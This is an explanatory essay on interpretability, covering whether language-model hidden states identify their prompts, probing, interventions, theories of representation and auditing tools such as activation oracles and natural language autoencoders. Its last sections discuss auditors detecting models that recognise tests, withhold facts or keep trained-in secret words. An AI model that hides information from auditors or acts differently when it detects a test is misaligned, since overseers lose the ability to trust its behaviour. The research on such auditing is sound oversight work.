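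The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce one, using the task with two names and Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested stores only whether the giver is the first or second person named. They intervened in each model's middle layer, and their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks of up to eight layers.

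The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also fitted the algorithm, though less accurately, to the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training.

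These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model cannot solve the task, so the map must have learned which changes to the state make the model output the right name. DAS encourages this because it trains the map to make the model produce the predicted output.

A second experiment used small networks that receive four vectors and decide whether the first two match exactly when the last two do. The accuracy of two proposed algorithms fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but not with non-linear maps, so the relevant variables may still have been present. The most complex maps still exceeded 80% on untrained networks. One algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small rather than to missing information.

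### What could justify a restricted map

To keep the map from doing the task itself, researchers most often allow only linear maps. A linear map can rotate the state but cannot act as a table with a separate entry for each input. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Because the model passes this test only once it has learned the task, the test is more informative than one it passes with random weights.

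The architecture provides another reason to prefer linear maps. Every attention head and feed-forward network starts by multiplying the normalised state by a matrix, so the next layer can immediately use a property that lies along a single direction. But feed-forward networks are non-linear, and several layers together can use properties that no linear map isolates. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. They lean towards linear maps but say they cannot justify the preference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even these maps may partly learn the task.

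Testing how well maps generalise is a way to choose between them without assuming linearity. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training, so holding out sentences was not a strict enough test. A map that has found how the model represents the giver's position should work for any names the model can handle. Comparing the result with an untrained model is another useful control, because equal accuracy on both means the map has not found anything the model learned.

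Using a linear map does not guarantee finding the right mechanism either. Liu and Chen used DAS with a single direction, which is about as restricted as a map can be. When they trained it on models whose planted pathways could push units out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended on them from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. They have not tested the penalty on larger models.

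Grant and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states that have the intended variable values. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone cut the drift to about a fifth of what ordinary DAS produced, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. But reducing the distance does not by itself show that the model is using its usual mechanism, because the misleading interventions in Liu and Chen's experiments often produced states close to natural ones.

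### A formula that binds words to roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested a much more specific restriction in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They proposed that a model represents a sentence as a set of words, each bound to a role such as subject or object. They then tried to replace the model's own representations with the output of a formula that has this structure.

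Adding one vector per word would lose the word order. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whichever animal chases the other. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes the same point about number sequences, since 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same numbers and differ only in order.

The formula avoids this by combining each word vector with a role vector through the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the two sentences give different grids of numbers:

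| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| "cats chase dogs" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| "dogs chase cats" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

(For simplicity, the table leaves out the verb.) The full formula is

E = W(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for a word, *r*ᵢ the vector for its role and ⊗ the tensor product. The matrix W and vector *b* convert the summed grid into a vector of the model's size.

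This formula is far less flexible than the coin table because no term depends on two words at once. With 100 words and five roles, there are 10 billion possible combinations, and the formula must account for all their states with 100 word vectors, five role vectors and one shared conversion. McCoy and colleagues also fit it to the model's states rather than its answers, so unlike in DAS, finding an unnatural state that happens to produce the right output doesn't improve the fit.

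The researchers applied the method to seven language models. They looked most closely at GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which they studied on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. In the substitution test, the model continues from the formula's vectors instead of its own representations, and the researchers report that its behaviour stays largely the same. The largest difference in performance was 2.36%, in arithmetic, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet.

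They also edited the representations. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective, and the model behaved as if given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The Insider reports that such edits worked in 90% of cases on average. Each edit corresponds to a specific change in the prompt, so researchers can compare the result with the model's behavior on the edited sentence. The edited vector will almost never equal that sentence's natural state, but in this experiment an approximate match was usually enough.

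The formula McCoy and colleagues fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is an easier test than the one the non-linear maps failed, because the formula had been fitted to sentences with "scientist" in other roles, whereas the maps were tested on names absent from their training data. The result is still good evidence against memorisation, since a table of complete sentences would have no entry for the new combination.

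These results are evidence that the representations have approximately this structure and that the model's later computation responds to it. They do not explain how the model determines which word is the subject, because the researchers supply the roles.

The Insider reports another experiment, in which a separate model learned to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's internal representations. It did better with the formula's versions than with the real ones, scoring 96% rather than 71% in one case. The researchers take this as a sign that the network follows the symbolic structure only approximately. The formula's vectors contain only words and roles, while the real ones also contain whatever else the model has computed. If the real representations identify their sentences, no information has been lost, and the lower score reflects the separate model's difficulty in telling the words and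 roles apart from everything else.

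## Does the model use what its states contain, and do they represent it?

Suppose the toy model with the states 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01 ends every sentence with a cat emoji if the state is below 0.5 and a cooking pot emoji if it is above. The states contain both the subject and the language of each prompt, but the model uses only the subject, because English and French sentences about the same subject get the same emoji. A state near 0 could represent "animal" or only "cat", and we can't tell which from the four prompts because they mention no other animal.

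Injectivity guarantees that information about the prompt is present, and interventions can test whether the model uses it. To say what a state represents, researchers also need an account of what representation is.

### Probes find properties that the task does not need

If models kept only what their task requires, a successful probe would be evidence of use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tests whether they do, using training data in which the researchers controlled whether the task required a given property. The properties were a sentence's tense and whether its subject or object was singular or plural. Probes detected these properties about equally well whether or not the task required them. This held even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so the properties did not come from vectors trained on other text.

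The researchers also built an artificial task in which the probe had to detect a particular character in a string. They varied whether the character fully explained the correct answer, partly explained it or was unrelated to it. Probes detected the character well above chance even when it occurred as random noise.

These results are less surprising given that probes can do well on networks with random weights, and that training puts little pressure on a network to remove differences that do not affect the loss.

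### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took a property out of the hidden states and measured how much worse the model then performed. They studied BERT, whose states have 768 numbers, and worked on the final layer in four steps:

1. They train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the states.
2. They project the states so that this classifier's scores no longer vary.
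3. They train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat the projection, until the best classifier is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
4. They pass the projected states to BERT's output step and measure how often it predicts the correct word.

If a classifier scores a state h by w·h, the projected state is

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, with w = (1, 1), the state (3, 2) has a score of 5. The projection subtracts (2.5, 2.5), which leaves (0.5, −0.5), whose score is 0.

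Removing any direction can damage a state, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the result of removing the same number of random directions. The table shows the results when BERT can see the word it has to predict. BERT's accuracy with intact states is about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
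|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase in 85% of cases, but removing this information slightly improves BERT's word predictions. Removing the broad part of speech, which a probe finds only a little more often, lowers prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with the drop in prediction accuracy after removal, although six properties are too few to establish a general pattern.

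Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but two of their controls weaken this conclusion. In one, removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. In the other, they gave the output step the correct labels and retrained it. This restored accuracy to above 92% for the other five properties but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

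They repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's training. Accuracy was about 57% with intact states. Removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by 0.8 or 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore help BERT slightly when it has to guess a word from its context. Removing information about dependency labels gave the same accuracy as removing random directions, 4.7%, so this test provides no evidence that BERT uses it.

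An unchanged output also doesn't show whether earlier layers used the property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the final layer. The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that a probe can easily extract a property at a point where the remaining computation hardly depends on it.

### What "removing" means when a state still identifies its prompt

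Projecting out a few directions rarely makes two different states equal. Removing 36 directions from states of 768 numbers makes two states equal only if they already agreed in the other 732 directions. The edited states therefore probably still identify their sentences, and anyone who knows the sentence can work out where its phrases start. This is not proven, since the injectivity theorem does not cover BERT or directions that researchers choose by looking at the states.

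A model's state for each word could have three numbers, where the first is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the other two are random and different for every word. If the vocabulary has thousands of words and the first number is set to 0, a linear classifier can barely tell nouns from verbs. A lookup table of words can still do so without error, because the other two numbers identify the word.

To remove the property for every possible reader, an edit would have to go much further and make each state equally compatible with both answers. At least one noun and one verb would then have to share each edited state. The same reasoning applies to any property that the prompt determines, so no edit can remove all information about such a property while still giving every prompt its own state.

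Amnesic probing only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a property. This may be enough if the rest of the model is also limited in what it can extract. BERT has only a shallow output step after its final layer, and that step is unlikely to work like a lookup table of words. But a middle layer is followed by many non-linear layers, which might recover the property from what remains. The output could then stay unchanged even if the model uses the property.

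For the same reason, Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that the model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. Their claim holds only if the rest of the model cannot extract anything the probe misses.

### The directions that affect prediction

Another approach is to look for the directions in a state that affect prediction, without choosing a property in advance, and compare them with the directions that separate prompts. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) does this for the last-token state at the middle layer of several models. It is a single-author preprint, and its estimates for the largest models have a serious weakness.

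For each of a set of short texts, Bell computes the gradient g of the prediction loss with respect to the state. It points in the direction in which a small change to the state raises the loss fastest. The average over texts,

Σ = average of g gᵀ

is a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which prediction is most sensitive to small changes. Bell takes the first 128 of them, either removes them from the state or keeps only them, and runs the remaining layers. The KL divergence between the original and new next-token distributions measures the effect. The table gives the median in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

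| Model | Length of state | After removing the 128 directions | After keeping only the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

In Mistral-7B, removing the supposedly most sensitive directions has almost no effect on the prediction, while keeping only those directions ruins it. In the GPT-2 models, removing them harms the prediction more than keeping only them, though both harm it a great deal.

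A direction can be sensitive without distinguishing one prompt from another. Suppose a prediction depends on

*y* = 100*a* + *b*

where *a* is 0.01 for every prompt and *b* ranges from −5 to 5. A small change in *a* affects *y* a hundred times as much as the same change in *b*, but all the differences between prompts come from *b*. Copying *a* from one prompt to another changes nothing, and setting it to 0 shifts *y* by only 1.

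Bell ran the corresponding swap on 25 pairs of texts in Mistral-7B. When he replaced the 128 sensitive directions with those from the other text in the pair, the model's top prediction stayed the same in 96% of cases. When he replaced everything else instead, it stayed the same in 12% of cases and matched the other text's prediction in 52%. Bell concludes that the content the prediction depends on is outside the sensitive directions.

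The 128 directions may not be especially sensitive, however. For the three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Bell estimated them from only 200 texts. To check their stability, he split 400 new texts into two halves and computed the directions separately for each half. In Mistral-7B, the directions from one half accounted for 99% of the squared gradients in that half but only 6.7% in the other. A random choice of 128 directions out of 4,096 would account for about 3.1%.

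On new texts, the directions Bell removed were only about twice as sensitive as random ones. The Mistral results may mainly show that a model tolerates losing 3% of its state but not losing the other 97%. Removing 128 random directions would test this. Bell says that results based on these directions reflect the sample of texts rather than a stable feature of the large models.

The results for TinyLlama and Phi-2 are probably more reliable because they are based on 2,000 texts each, although Bell writes that stable directions require many more texts than there are numbers in the state. Size alone does not explain the difference from GPT-2, since TinyLlama and GPT-2 XL have states of similar length. Bell suggests that differences in architecture and amount of training may explain it, but did not vary them separately.

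The reversal in GPT-2 Small also depends on how many directions Bell removes. Removing 32 directions worsens the model's predictions by 2.28 nats, while keeping only those 32 worsens them by 5.18, so removal is less harmful, as in Mistral. Removal becomes the more harmful of the two somewhere between 64 and 128 directions.

If the differences between prompts were spread evenly over all directions, any *k* directions out of *d* would contain about √(*k*/*d*) of the distance between two states, or 18% for 128 directions in Mistral-7B. Bell's measurements on ten models are close to the values this formula gives. In TinyLlama, the sensitive directions and random directions each contained 23.77% of the distance to the nearest other state. These results give little sign that a separate part of the state identifies prompts. Bell says he first took such measurements as evidence for two channels,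 one for identity and one for behaviour, but no longer does.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that a state can identify its prompt even when the model can no longer use that state properly. Bell added random noise to Mistral's states until the next-token distribution had changed by about 7 nats, more than when he kept only the 128 directions. Comparing each noisy state with 500 candidates still identified the right prompt in 93% to 95% of cases.

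### The part of a state that a model can report

Averages over ordinary text can miss information that a model needs only for certain tasks. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) presents evidence of this from Claude models. The study looks for directions that make a model more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

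The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state affects the final layer. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix then gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for instance, is the one that most raises the score of "spider", averaged over many contexts. Averaging favours directions with a consistent effect. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Bell's method averages squares instead, so it would count that direction as highly sensitive.

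The researchers define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense. Without the limit, the token directions might span the whole space, because there are more of them than there are numbers in a state. In the middle and later layers, about 25 directions are active at a typical position. They account for at most 10% of the states' variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

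Some of the words the lens finds are intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contain the direction for "spider". Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that require such a step, these replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases.

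To test whether this small part of the state has a special role, the researchers computed a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside the J-space explained 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping only that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the J-space at its original values. So most of the effect of swapping the rest passed through the J-space in later layers.

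They also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. For some ranges of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model remained almost as good at judging the sentiment of a text, copying an answer from a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. Its performance on mathematical problems also fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

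A test with a Spanish passage shows why a model may use information in its states for one task but not another. The researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
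| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Does the passage change language partway? (It contains a French sentence.) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, "Spanish" or the equivalent label appeared about equally often in all four tasks, but it affected the answers only in the first two. Continuing a passage in Spanish also requires the model to use the passage's language, so the model has a way of using that information that does not depend on this direction.

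The lens can also fail to find information that a model is using. When given text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke new lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. A probe that finds "Spanish" may therefore have found a direction that the current task doesn't need, and a model may still be using information when the lens finds no sign of it.

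The researchers compare the J-space to a global workspace, which in neuroscience theory makes a small amount of information available to many parts of the brain at once. The interventions do not depend on this comparison. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) take no position on the workspace interpretation. They show mathematically that the lens tends to find directions along which small changes grow strongly and coherently as they pass through the network. Such directions are good candidates for information that many later steps can use, but a direction with a strong effect in only one context could be just as important in that context. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name.

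### When does information become representation?

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they began to train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, for example to tell from a scan whether a person is looking at a face or a house. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if one can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false because decodability is a poor guide to content. A classifier may rely on differences in activity that no other part of the brain responds to.

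In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, De Brigard also rejects the view that such classifiers can show which patterns represent which categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) instead define representation partly by its effects. On their account, a pattern of activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later brain regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

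In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a part of a language model represents a property if it contains information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Philosophers commonly include the possibility of error because it distinguishes representation from mere correlation. Tree rings, for example, correlate with a tree's age but can't misrepresent it in the way that a map can show a bridge that doesn't exist.

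BERT's final layer appears to meet the first criterion with respect to phrase boundaries, but it is unclear whether it meets the second. The case that the direction for "spider" represents the animal is stronger, because the direction contains information about the animal and the number of legs in the answer depends on it. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" makes the model's internal state wrong about the animal in the question, and the model then answers with the number of legs an ant has.

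A component's function is harder to establish than its effect. Kriegeskorte and Douglas can appeal to successful behaviour, and biologists can appeal to evolution to say what a brain region is for. Training might play the role of evolution in a language model, because it keeps changes that improve prediction. An untrained network whose states happen to affect its output in the right way would then fail a test of function, even though it passes a test of information alone.

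### Can a state be wrong about its prompt?

Injectivity seems to rule out error. If a state represents the prompt that produces it, it is always right about that prompt and all its properties. On this argument, a state identifies its prompt the way a fingerprint identifies a person, but it does not represent anything, because it cannot be wrong.

The argument works only for states the model computes normally. If a hardware fault or a researcher replaces the state for "The cat sleeps" with the state for "Le chat dort", the model continues as if the prompt had been French. If what a state represents depends on how the model normally uses it, the replacement state misrepresents the prompt. So a state that identifies its input can still misrepresent the actual prompt after such a replacement, even if it never does in normal operation.

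But this kind of error is too easy to produce to tell us much. The same replacement also gives the wrong number of letters, 10 instead of 12, and usually the wrong bits of a cryptographic hash, yet this doesn't show that the model represents the hash. The possibility of error counts toward representation only if the model also uses the information. For the model to represent a bit of the hash, some later step would have to respond to that bit.

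A component of the state can also misrepresent the prompt while the complete state still identifies it. Suppose a model reads a passage in Portuguese, but the component it uses to answer questions about language takes the value it normally has for Spanish. When asked to name an author who wrote in that language, the model answers "García Márquez". A perfect inverter would still recover the Portuguese passage from the complete state.

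Injectivity therefore neither guarantees representation nor rules it out. It means that a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the input from the complete state, whereas errors of this kind depend on a particular component and how the rest of the model uses it.

The swap between "Spanish" and "French" produces such an error on purpose. The direction for "French" misrepresents the passage's language, and the model answers with a French author, but the rest of the computation still has enough information to continue the passage in Spanish. Asking whether "the state" as a whole is right or wrong would be misleading, because different tasks depend on different parts of it.

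A sceptic can object that errors researchers cause by altering a model's states are weak evidence, since the altered states are usually unnatural and a flexible enough alignment map can fit almost any algorithm. Errors the model makes without intervention avoid this problem. If a model sometimes treats Portuguese passages as Spanish, researchers could check whether the component has its usual value for Spanish when this happens. They could then set it to its usual value for Portuguese and see whether the mistakes disappear.

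Such a test would also help determine what the component represents. If its value is the same for Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, and the model handles all three alike, "Spanish" is the wrong description. The component might represent "Iberian Romance language", in which case it represented the Portuguese passage correctly and the mistake arose later. As with the toy state that could mean "animal" or "cat", choosing between the descriptions requires testing inputs that fit one but not the other.

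### The case for information alone

Someone who holds that carrying information is enough for representation can reply that requiring the possibility of error confuses a state with whatever reads it. On this view, a state either varies with a property or does not, and mistakes arise when a later step misreads it. In the Portuguese example, the full state is correct and the model misreads it. An advantage of this view is that researchers can measure information without first deciding what a component is for.

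It also suits some purposes well. For example, if an attacker can recover a user's name from stored states, that is a privacy risk whether or not the model uses the name or could misrepresent it.

The problem is that an injective model then represents every property of its prompt, including the hash, and so does a network with random weights. Defenders can accept this and say that "represents" was never meant to explain behaviour. Or they can require the information to be easy to extract, perhaps by a linear probe, arguing that later layers can only use what they can extract. This requirement excludes the hash and is the most plausible version of the decoder's dictum.

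Even this version would count the phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer as represented. A linear probe finds them easily, but removing them does not reduce word accuracy when the word is visible. A defender can say that BERT represents them there without using them. Under Kriegeskorte and Douglas's definition, they would not be represented unless some later step used them. The two sides can agree on everything the experiment measured and still disagree about what "represent" means.

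## What does someone auditing a model gain?

An auditor might want to know whether a model recognised a test, withheld a fact from its user, or followed an instruction that its answer doesn't mention. Hidden states seem a natural place to look. But a model computes its states from the text and its weights, so an auditor who has both can compute the same states, up to rounding. In exact arithmetic,

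I(Y;R|S,θ) = 0

for any property Y, where R is the state, S is the text processed so far and θ is the weights. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the tokens the program picks become part of the text. An intervention such as steering does, because the state then also depends on the added vector.

Internal states make it easier for an auditor who has the transcript to find out what the model computed. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the text and the weights determine that it computes "spider" before answering "8". Finding this step from billions of weights is very hard, but an auditor can read it almost immediately from a direction in the middle layers.

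Injectivity means that a model's internal states determine its input text, so it is most useful to someone who has the stored states but not the text. It creates a difficulty for an auditor who has the transcript, because a tool that appears to read the model's computation may only be reconstructing the prompt and answering from that.

### Do descriptions of states reveal more than the text?

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes in another model's hidden states and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary language. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these descriptions contain anything that can't be learned from the input text. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

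The study compared two methods. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into an ordinary copy of the model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions and gives it the states at every position in a layer. The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods and covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the same language model received the text and the question but no hidden states. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

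| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though its scoring was more lenient. It had one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser, and one correct answer was enough. With Llama, LIT beat the baseline on two kinds of question, athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and their sports (0.84 against 0.76). This may be partly because LIT gave shorter answers and the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens.

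The baseline's success is unsurprising, because it had the text and weights that produced the states. That success means an auditor cannot use these questions to tell whether a verbaliser is reading the target model, whose states it receives.

To test reconstruction directly, Li and colleagues then trained an inverter on 8.8 million passages, used it to recover the input text from the states of layer 15, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question, the same as LIT. When the best inverter had only one state, the average was about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes.

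They also created a dataset, PersonaQA, to test whether the verbaliser can report knowledge that only the target model has. They trained the target on biographies of invented people and gave its states to a verbaliser that had never seen them. In one version, the facts fitted common associations with each name, and LIT named the correct country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, and LIT scored at most 8% on any attribute. The verbaliser's answers about the model trained on shuffled facts matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

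In a third version, where the attributes were invented as well as the people, both methods scored zero. This test is severe because the verbaliser would have to produce names it had never encountered. The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are ordinary words.

The researchers also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser but not the target. LIT then gave the "correct" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues say a faithful verbaliser should score zero. That is slightly too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so a guess would sometimes be right. But most of the scores were well above one in ten.

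### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism in *Activation Oracles* by training verbalisers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a given set of states.

They built their own version of the shuffled persona test, in which the prompt contains only a name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without this training to about 14% with it. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the amount of training made no clear difference there. The highest achievable score is unknown. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset, so the facts may be hard to extract from these states by any method.

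In another test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word was not in the text, so reconstructing the prompt could not have revealed it. But an auditor could instead make the model continue a sentence that begins "The secret is". This was the best method without internal access, and the oracle matched or beat it on only two of three secret-keeping tasks.

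Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, applied the released oracles to safety-related tasks. In one experiment, they gave a model mathematical problems, some of which lacked a necessary quantity. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning on both the complete and incomplete versions of a problem. The oracle received only the states for the phrase. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

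The states in the two versions should differ, because each state depends on all the earlier text. So the information was probably available, but the oracle could not extract it. Even if it had, that would not have shown that the oracle was reading the model's reasoning, because the missing quantity is a fact about the prompt.

They also edited a model's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to reconsider, without changing the words that marked the reconsideration, such as "Wait". Across 15 edited cases, whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

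Another control gives the oracle no states. On subjects that Chinese models avoid, such as the persecution of Falun Gong, the oracle sometimes revealed more without states than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship inherited from the model it was built on. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), a conference version of this work, lists the oracle's own language-model abilities as a separate explanation for apparent successes.

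The oracles did better when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The output was nearly identical to the normal text, but the oracle detected the change, while a language model that read only the text did not. In this case, the states contain information that the prompt and the original weights do not determine.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage reconstruction during training. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the internal states for that part. This change produced the largest single improvement on their benchmark.

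They also found that an oracle needs enough states. When asked why a model was about to reconsider, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last state and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. Checking whether repeated answers agree also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time. Only about a fifth of cases met that condition.

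Bauer and colleagues concede that auditors can often learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought. They expect oracles to be most useful when a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Descriptions that can reconstruct a state

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the target model. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training reduces

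‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original state and ĥ the rebuilt one. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

A good reconstruction does not show that the description explains the model's computation, because the prompt itself could serve as the description. The second network starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers, so given the exact prompt, it could in principle recompute the state almost perfectly. The first stage of training also encourages descriptions of the text, since it uses summaries of the text before each state.

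Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not require faithful descriptions and that some descriptions contain false details about the input, so they check important findings by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line included "rabbit", a word the model had not yet written. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions into states and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed about half the time.

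This is better evidence than the description alone, because a reader could have guessed "rabbit" from the text. It shows that the description helped the researchers find a direction that affects what the model writes.

Evaluation awareness is harder to check. The descriptions mention a suspected test more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often once researchers rewrite the tests to be more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state recording only how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way. This objection is strong because artificiality is a property of the prompt, so any state that identifies the prompt also contains information about how artificial it is.

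*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with the text. One of its tasks uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers give Qwen3-8B either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its hidden states, and ask in 32 ways for attributes such as the writer's native language. If the model answers as well from the text, the descriptions reveal only what it could already report.

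### A test that reconstruction cannot pass

Researchers can separate reading the model from reconstructing the prompt by keeping the text the same and changing the model. Suppose they train one copy to associate Maria Silva with pizza and another with sushi. Both copies receive the prompt "My name is Maria Silva". A verbaliser that has learned neither fact then receives their states and must choose between the two foods.

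A verbaliser that only reconstructs the prompt recovers the same sentence from both copies. It has no basis for giving different answers, so its accuracy averages 50% over the two copies, however good its reconstruction. A verbaliser that reads what each copy has learned could reach 100%. Li and colleagues propose a related test of whether the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the target's states. The test uses inputs that the target and the verbaliser answer differently.

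The test should use models and facts that were not in the verbaliser's training data. Otherwise the verbaliser could learn to recognise each copy from its states and recall the answer. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would still have to intervene on the state and check that the description and the model's answer change together.

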